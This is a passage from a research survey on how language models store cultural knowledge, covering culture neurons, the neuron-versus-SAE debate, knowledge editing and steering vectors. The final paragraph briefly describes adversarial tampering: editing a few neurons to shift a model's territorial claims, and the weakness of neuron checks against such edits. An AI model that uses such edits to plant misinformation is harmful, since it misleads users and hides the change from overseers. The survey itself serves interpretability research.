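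The paper does not explain why Qwen differs, but its sample answers suggest a reason. Qwen usually resists by openly contradicting the prompt, as it did in 12 of the 15 resisting answers that Arif and colleagues read. Llama mentioned the false norm in only one of 15 and otherwise gave the advice it would have given without it. A keyword search of all the resisting answers found correcting language in 80 percent of Qwen's, 23 percent of Gemma's and 4 percent of Llama's. If Qwen resists in roughly the same way each time, a single feature can indicate that it is resisting. Llama's resisting answers have less in common, apart from being unaffected by the false norm.

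The activity of Qwen's best feature at layer 34 fits this explanation. When the prompt contained a false norm, the feature was active before 89 percent of the answers that resisted the norm and 37 percent of the others. It was also active when the norm was true, before 65 percent of the answers that went against it and 17 percent of those that followed it. The feature therefore seems to track whether Qwen is about to depart from what the prompt states, even when the statement is true. Someone who looked only at the false norms might have labelled it a feature for accurate cultural knowledge.

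Arif and colleagues then changed features while Qwen wrote 200 answers. Qwen resisted in 46.2 percent of cases without any change, and switching off a feature associated with resistance did not alter that figure. Switching the feature on raised it to 49.5 percent, and tripling the feature's strength had no further effect. The wording of most answers did change, so the intervention was affecting the model's output.

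Intervening earlier in Qwen's processing did change its behaviour. When the researchers erased the false norm at its own position in the prompt before layer 24, resistance rose from 47.0 to 76.5 percent. Erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance only to 54.5 percent, because by then other parts of the state had picked up the information. Arif and colleagues infer that many directions carry the decision at these layers and that a single feature only reads it out, so turning off one copy of the decision would leave the others in place.

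Researchers could misinterpret culture neurons, because a neuron that fires reliably on questions about Iran may only reflect what earlier neurons computed. Using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons does not solve this problem.

### The case for neurons

The case for neurons begins with the claim that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that such mixtures came mostly from ordinary design flaws in early image models and from weak tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one of these models, InceptionV1, had seemed interpretable. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy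 to interpret. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Image models are weak evidence for how a language model stores festivals, but in November Goodfire published a companion study of a language model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model increased its average prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

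Tigges and colleagues also traced which other parts of the model drive a neuron and which parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's uses into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. An appendix describes a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

Another model tested the descriptions by using them to predict where each neuron would fire. It could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible simulation could have undone.

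If these results hold for the models in the culture studies, they are a new reason to distrust firing counts. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the highest or lowest 3 percent of its values. Firing counts include every gate value above zero, so they may mostly reflect activity that hardly affects the model. Counting only the extreme activations might work better.

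Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work mostly studied what makes it fire. They wrote the post in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like a random mixture, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

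In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is plausible because each MLP neuron has only one fixed vector to add or subtract. For example, a neuron that adds "rice" might help with questions about a Korean breakfast, an Indian wedding and a Spanish Sunday lunch. Those questions would look as scattered as the ones that the top culture-general neuron in Gemma-3-12B helps with, even though the "rice" neuron always makes the same contribution.

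But a neuron with a clear meaning may not be specific to one culture. Masking the "John" neuron removes its contribution to both facts, and masking a "rice" neuron would affect several countries. If most neurons are like this, spillover between countries comes from concepts their customs share. An SAE would not necessarily reduce it, because masking a feature that represents only rice would cause the same spillover.

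Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. A model might therefore have separate neurons that contribute sesame, January, harvest and western India to its answers about Makar Sankranti, but no neuron for the festival as a whole. This would explain why researchers have to mask thousands of neurons to produce large effects. It would also mean that a search for neurons active only for Marathi culture misses many of the neurons those answers depend on, because the ones for sesame and January are active in other contexts too.

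SAEs became popular partly because a few features can often account for a model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one reason to replace neurons with SAE features. The paper then traces the steps behind a model's answers through its neurons, using gradients to estimate effects, as Yamamoto and colleagues do for culture.

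Trained tools can still do better than neurons at some tasks. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher may therefore be better off with a classifier if the goal is only to tell whether a text is about Iran, but has more reason to study neurons to learn how the model answers questions about Iran.

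### Superposition in one part of the model

Both sides could be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress information in this way in the residual stream but not in the neurons themselves. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that the residual stream needs compression more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has only 4,096 numbers per token, or one for every 112 MLP neurons, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

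Linsefors presents this as a belief, supported partly by work on toy models. If it is correct, SAEs are a sensible tool for the residual stream, where Zou and colleagues used them. But superposition in the stream would not show that the culture neurons in MLP layers are mixtures. The festival example would describe the stream, which carries signals between neurons, and masking a neuron would remove one clear contribution to it.

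### How many neurons each token needs

The strongest numerical challenge to Goodfire's account is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which the group inneratom-ai published in late November 2026. Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, so the group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many neurons they had to keep on every token to limit the increase in prediction error to the same 2.9 percent.

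Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary (dense) models:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
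| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also questions how Goodfire counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. If that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. If a router sent most words about food to one expert, that expert's neurons could look like food neurons without being selective themselves. The models in the main culture studies have no router, so this problem would arise only if the search were extended to mixture-of-experts models.

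These results concern how many neurons a model needs, but they don't show whether each neuron has a clear meaning. Even if a model uses 286,000 neurons for one token, people might still be able to understand what each one contributes. The group says it will next test Cammarata's estimate that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90 percent of neurons have one main job.

Yamamoto and colleagues' method selects at most about 13,300 MLP neurons in Gemma-3-27B as culture neurons, less than a twentieth of the number that the model needs for a typical token. Those neurons may determine whether the model answers a question about a festival correctly, but it needs many others to produce any answer at all. An explanation in terms of neurons could therefore be accurate at every step but too long for anyone to read.

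Like perplexity, average prediction error barely changes when a model loses rare knowledge. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed might therefore matter for customs even though they hardly matter for text in general. Running BLEnD on the reduced model would show whether they do.

The most useful experiment for choosing between neurons and SAE features would compare them in the same model. Researchers could select both with the same BLEnD questions, filter both for country names, and remove just enough of each to lower accuracy on Iran by ten points. They could then measure the damage to other countries, common sense and ordinary text. If removing features does less damage elsewhere, superposition is probably hiding some of the separation between cultures. If the damage is about the same, the overlap more likely comes from what the cultures have in common.

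## Can a model's cultural behaviour be changed through these neurons?

So far, researchers have used a map of culture neurons to protect a model's cultural knowledge during further training. They have also drawn out what models know about particular countries by adding vectors to the residual stream. Editing culture neurons to correct a model's mistakes about customs is still only a proposal.

### Why damage is a poor guide to repair

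Masking shows that a model needs certain neurons to produce a correct answer, but correcting a model means changing its wrong answers. If a model places tilgul at the wrong festival, it may have no working association between tilgul and Makar Sankranti for masking to disrupt.

Breaking an answer is also easier than repairing one. Removing any necessary step will break it, while a repair has to make the model give the right festival for a given sweet, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other sweets. Namazifard and Galke suggest from their masking results that cultural knowledge can be "selectively isolated and edited", but masking tests only whether it can be isolated.

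Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject so that the model could no longer predict the answer. They then restored the original states of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which rewrites weights in a single MLP layer, to replace it with a false one. Such an edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

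The location of a fact was a poor guide to where editing it would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between how much restoring the states helped and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to only 94.8 percent.

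One reason is that ROME achieved, on average, more than 96 percent of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. But location also explained little with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these tests, it explained at most an additional 3.2 percent of the variation. Location predicted editing success no better when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing internal states, which is closer to masking.

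They suggest that a change in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream, so a fact could sit in a few layers even though many others could have stored it. They tested two older models with short English prompts about simple facts, and they compared layers, not neurons. Knowledge of manners in a newer model might behave differently, but anyone who wants to edit culture neurons would have to show that it does.

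### Training around the culture-general neurons

Knowing where these neurons are may still help people avoid damaging a model's abilities. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task, can harm abilities that the task doesn't use. Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether they could limit this harm by using their map of culture-general neurons, which matter for questions about many countries. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on QNLI and MRPC, two tests of sentence understanding, and changed only about 10 percent of the model's parameters.

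One version updated the modules with the most culture-general neurons. These were the MLP modules in layer 7 and layers 9 to 14, which together contain 3,880 of the 8,087 culture-general neurons. The other version updated modules with no culture-general neurons, mostly attention modules and MLP modules close to the output.

In the main experiment, the model improved at the task it was training on in both versions. Its scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell when training changed the modules rich in culture-general neurons, but hardly moved when it changed the others. The size of the training steps, known as the learning rate, also mattered:

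| Learning rate | Modules with many culture-general neurons updated | Modules with none updated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Almost no effect on cultural scores | Almost no effect |
| 0.00003 (main experiment) | Cultural scores fell | Little effect |
| 0.00005 | Cultural scores fell early in training | Cultural scores fell later in training |

Choosing the right modules therefore reduced the harm at moderate learning rates, while a low enough rate avoided it in either version.

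The experiment doesn't show that the culture-general neurons were the reason, because the two groups of modules also differ in type and depth. One group consists entirely of MLP modules in the lower and middle layers, whose output feeds into most of the rest of the model. Changing them might damage recall of chemistry or geography just as much, but Yamamoto and colleagues report only the two cultural tests and the two training tasks. A fairer comparison would use MLP modules of similar depth with fewer culture-general neurons and add a test of facts unrelated to culture.

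The experiment also tests whole modules rather than individual neurons. Each MLP module in Gemma-3-12B has 15,360 neurons. The module in layer 13 has the most culture-general neurons, but only 785, or about 5 percent of its total. Updating the module changes the other 95 percent too. Freezing only the 785 neurons and training the rest would test whether those neurons need protection.

Yamamoto and colleagues similarly propose adding knowledge by training the other neurons in these modules on new customs, in the hope that the model would learn them without losing old ones. They also suggest applying knowledge-editing methods to the same modules. Neither idea has been tested. Editing these modules might work well for any kind of fact, not just cultural ones, because they are at about the same relative depth as the layers that existing methods edit. ROME and a related method usually edit layers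 4 to 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and the modules richest in culture-general neurons are in layers 7 to 14 of Gemma's 48. Both ranges run from about 15 to 30 percent of the way through the model.

### When the country goes unmentioned

Some cultural failures can be corrected without adding new knowledge, because the model can already give the right answer. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it gave the usual Japanese answer, "green". Veselovsky and colleagues call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 after a preprint in April 2025.

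In the preprint, Veselovsky and colleagues measured the gap with questions that have one American and one local answer, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They compared two ways of asking:

gap = share of local answers in English with "I live in Russia" − share of local answers in Russian without it

They did the same for Turkish, French and Bengali. The gap was 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in the larger Gemma 2 27B. It reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual.

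This comparison changes the language as well as the context, so a model that is simply bad at Bengali would also show a gap. But the gap shrank a lot when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question, so weak language skills can't explain most of the gap. The models could often choose the local answer but needed a stronger hint than the language of the question.

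It is less clear whether they should have chosen it. The benchmark treats language as a sign of where the user lives, but someone who writes in French may live in Senegal or Canada. Without a stated country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities, which may be reasonable when a question gives the location only as "here".

### Steering with one vector

Stating the country is not the only way to bring out local answers. Veselovsky and colleagues built a steering vector, which pushes the output towards some property when added to the internal state:

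v = average state with "I live in Turkey" − average state without it

h′ = h + αv

Both averages come from the last token of the prompt at one layer, and α sets the steering strength. The questions are otherwise the same, so their content largely cancels out and the vector mainly represents the effect of the added sentence.

The researchers used activation patching in Gemma 2 9B to find suitable layers, copying the final state of a prompt with a cultural cue into the run of a prompt without one. One prompt labelled its options with letters and the other with numbers. When the copied state came from a layer between about 23 and 30, the model often switched to the local answer but kept the labels of the prompt it was answering. The state therefore carried a cultural context and not just a finished answer, which would have brought its own label with it.

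Steering worked best in roughly the same part of the model, about layers 19 to 28. Location was a better guide to where to intervene than in the study by Hase and colleagues, but the task was also easier. Patching and steering both change the residual stream at the end of the prompt, while ROME rewrites weights that the model uses for every later question.

The vectors also worked for languages and topics that weren't used to build them. A vector built from English prompts led to more local answers in other languages, and one built only from questions about people's names helped with questions about cities and customs. Since a vector based on names can hardly contain facts about customs, it must have led later layers to use knowledge the model already had.

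Another explanation is that the vector just means "not American", since every question had one American option. Veselovsky and colleagues checked this for a more general vector, the average of the vectors for all cultures except the one they were testing. It still helped when each option came from a different culture. This is some evidence for a general mechanism that adapts answers to the culture suggested by the prompt, though the vector helped less than stating the country did.

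Making a model's answers more local can make them less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories and measured how similar the versions were. In Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 when the prompt stated the country, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. An automated judge also found these stories more stereotypical. Some of the increase in similarity is unavoidable, because stories set in Turkey will share place names and foods even if their plots differ.

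The preprint presents steering as a way around this problem and reports that steered stories are almost as varied as those written without a country in the prompt. The published version's abstract makes a more cautious claim, describing a fundamental trade-off between local accuracy and diversity.

### Steering with features for 22 countries

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They collected 4,334 statements about customs and daily life in 22 countries. About half came from an existing dataset in which every statement names its country. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to avoid country names and well-known facts.

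They looked for features whose activation a reveals the country c, using a measure called mutual information:

information = sum over all a and c of P(a, c) × log [P(a, c) ÷ (P(a) × P(c))]

A feature scores high if it is active mainly for one country, while a feature for breakfast that is equally active for every country scores zero. In Gemma-2-2B, 14.1 percent of the selected features came from layer 0 when the researchers used only statements with country names, but only 0.2 percent did when they added the other statements. Many of the layer 0 features had probably responded to the names themselves.

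For each selected feature, Khanuja and colleagues then calculated how much more active it was for the target country than for the others, and added the features' directions d to the residual stream in those proportions:

δ = average activation for the target country − average activation for the other countries

h′ = h + α(δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂ + …)

The test used creative prompts that mention no culture, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite. Two language models judged the steered answers against answers to the same prompts with "I am from Thailand" or the equivalent added. They rated how faithful each answer was to the culture and how rare its cultural details were. If the two judges disagreed, the result counted as a tie.

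In Gemma-2-9B, the steered answers won 48 percent of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24 percent. On rarity, they won 53 percent and lost 17. Combining steering with a stated country did even better, winning 55 percent on faithfulness and 59 percent on rarity against the stated country alone. The results on faithfulness varied widely between countries:

| Country | Steering won | Tie | Stating the country won |
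|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| Mexico | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| United States | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Russia | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Israel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Egypt | 5 | 9 | 11 |

These results may overstate how well steering works. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the lowest strength α at which steered answers scored higher on culture than answers to the prompt that mentions the country. Unless they used separate prompts to choose α, they picked the setting because it did well in the same comparison they report. "I am from Thailand" is also a weak request for Thai content, since the user states where they are from but doesn't ask for a Thai story.

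### Did the models already have the knowledge?

Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often have detailed cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. Their best examples are countries such as Thailand and South Korea, where answers to prompts that named no country scored 1.0 to 1.8 out of 10 on culture, but steering brought large gains. Steering changes none of the model's weights, so they infer that the knowledge was already in the model.

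But the steering vector itself carries information. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil. If the Greek statements often mention olives, the vector for Greece will strengthen that feature, whether or not the model associates olives with Greece. A steered story about a boy and his kite might then include an olive grove because the researchers' statements linked olives to Greece, and the model would only need to know what olives are.

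The names experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because they built the vector from one kind of question and tested it on others. Khanuja and colleagues could do the same by building a vector from statements about food and testing it on holidays. They could also check whether the rare customs in the steered answers are real. An invented custom would look rare to the judges, which are language models that may contain little information about rural Thailand.

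A failure of steering is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of a culture. For Egypt, steering alone lost to stating the country by 11 comparisons to 5, but when Khanuja and colleagues did both, the combination beat stating the country alone by 13 to 5. They suggest that the vector contains relevant knowledge but does not identify the country on its own, and they leave the reason open.

If a model can already answer questions about a custom correctly, a better prompt or a steering vector may be enough. If it never learned the custom, someone has to supply the information, either in the prompt or through further training. Asking direct questions that name the country, in several wordings, is a simple first check of whether the model knows the custom.

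### A culture or its clichés?

A model can mention Thailand more often without describing it better. Khanuja and colleagues warn that strong steering could produce caricatures and reinforce stereotypes. Their method is inherently prone to this because it selects what distinguishes a country from others and discards what countries have in common, which includes most of daily life, such as having breakfast, going to work and putting children to bed.

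A country may also stand out in a model's training data for reasons that have little to do with its customs. The features most specific to Russia mainly concern sanctions and international relations, while those for France and Italy include food. Khanuja and colleagues attribute this to the way the training data presents Russia. Using such features to steer a bedtime story towards "Russian culture" could add politics rather than Russian customs.

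The test rewards cultural content even where it may be out of place. Its prompts include requests to explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old and to describe a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars. A Greek parent who asks about photosynthesis may like an example with olive trees, but may equally want the same explanation as any other parent.

When Khanuja and colleagues combined steering with a stated country, the answers won more comparisons on rarity than they lost for all 22 countries, so steering doesn't merely add the most famous dish or monument. But rare customs can mislead too, because someone who read only about obscure Thai rituals would misunderstand how most Thais live day to day.

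BLEnD's short-answer questions could help to separate knowledge from cliché, because the benchmark records how local people's answers vary. Researchers could ask a steered model the same question many times and compare its answers with those of local people. If five people in Mexico name three different snacks and the model answers "tacos" every time, steering has produced a cliché, even though the answer might count as correct. Khanuja and colleagues also call for people from the cultures concerned to help design such systems, and these people would be better judges of what is faithful than two language models.

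Khanuja and colleagues warn of a separate risk, that adversaries could manipulate cultural features to generate misinformation or offensive text. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* shows informally that changing 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B one at a time can shift the model's claims about who owns certain territories, though the prompts were picked to make the effect visible. Checking known culture neurons would be a poor defence against such tampering, because Hase and colleagues could change the same fact in GPT-J by editing any of many layers, including layers where tracing had found little sign of it.
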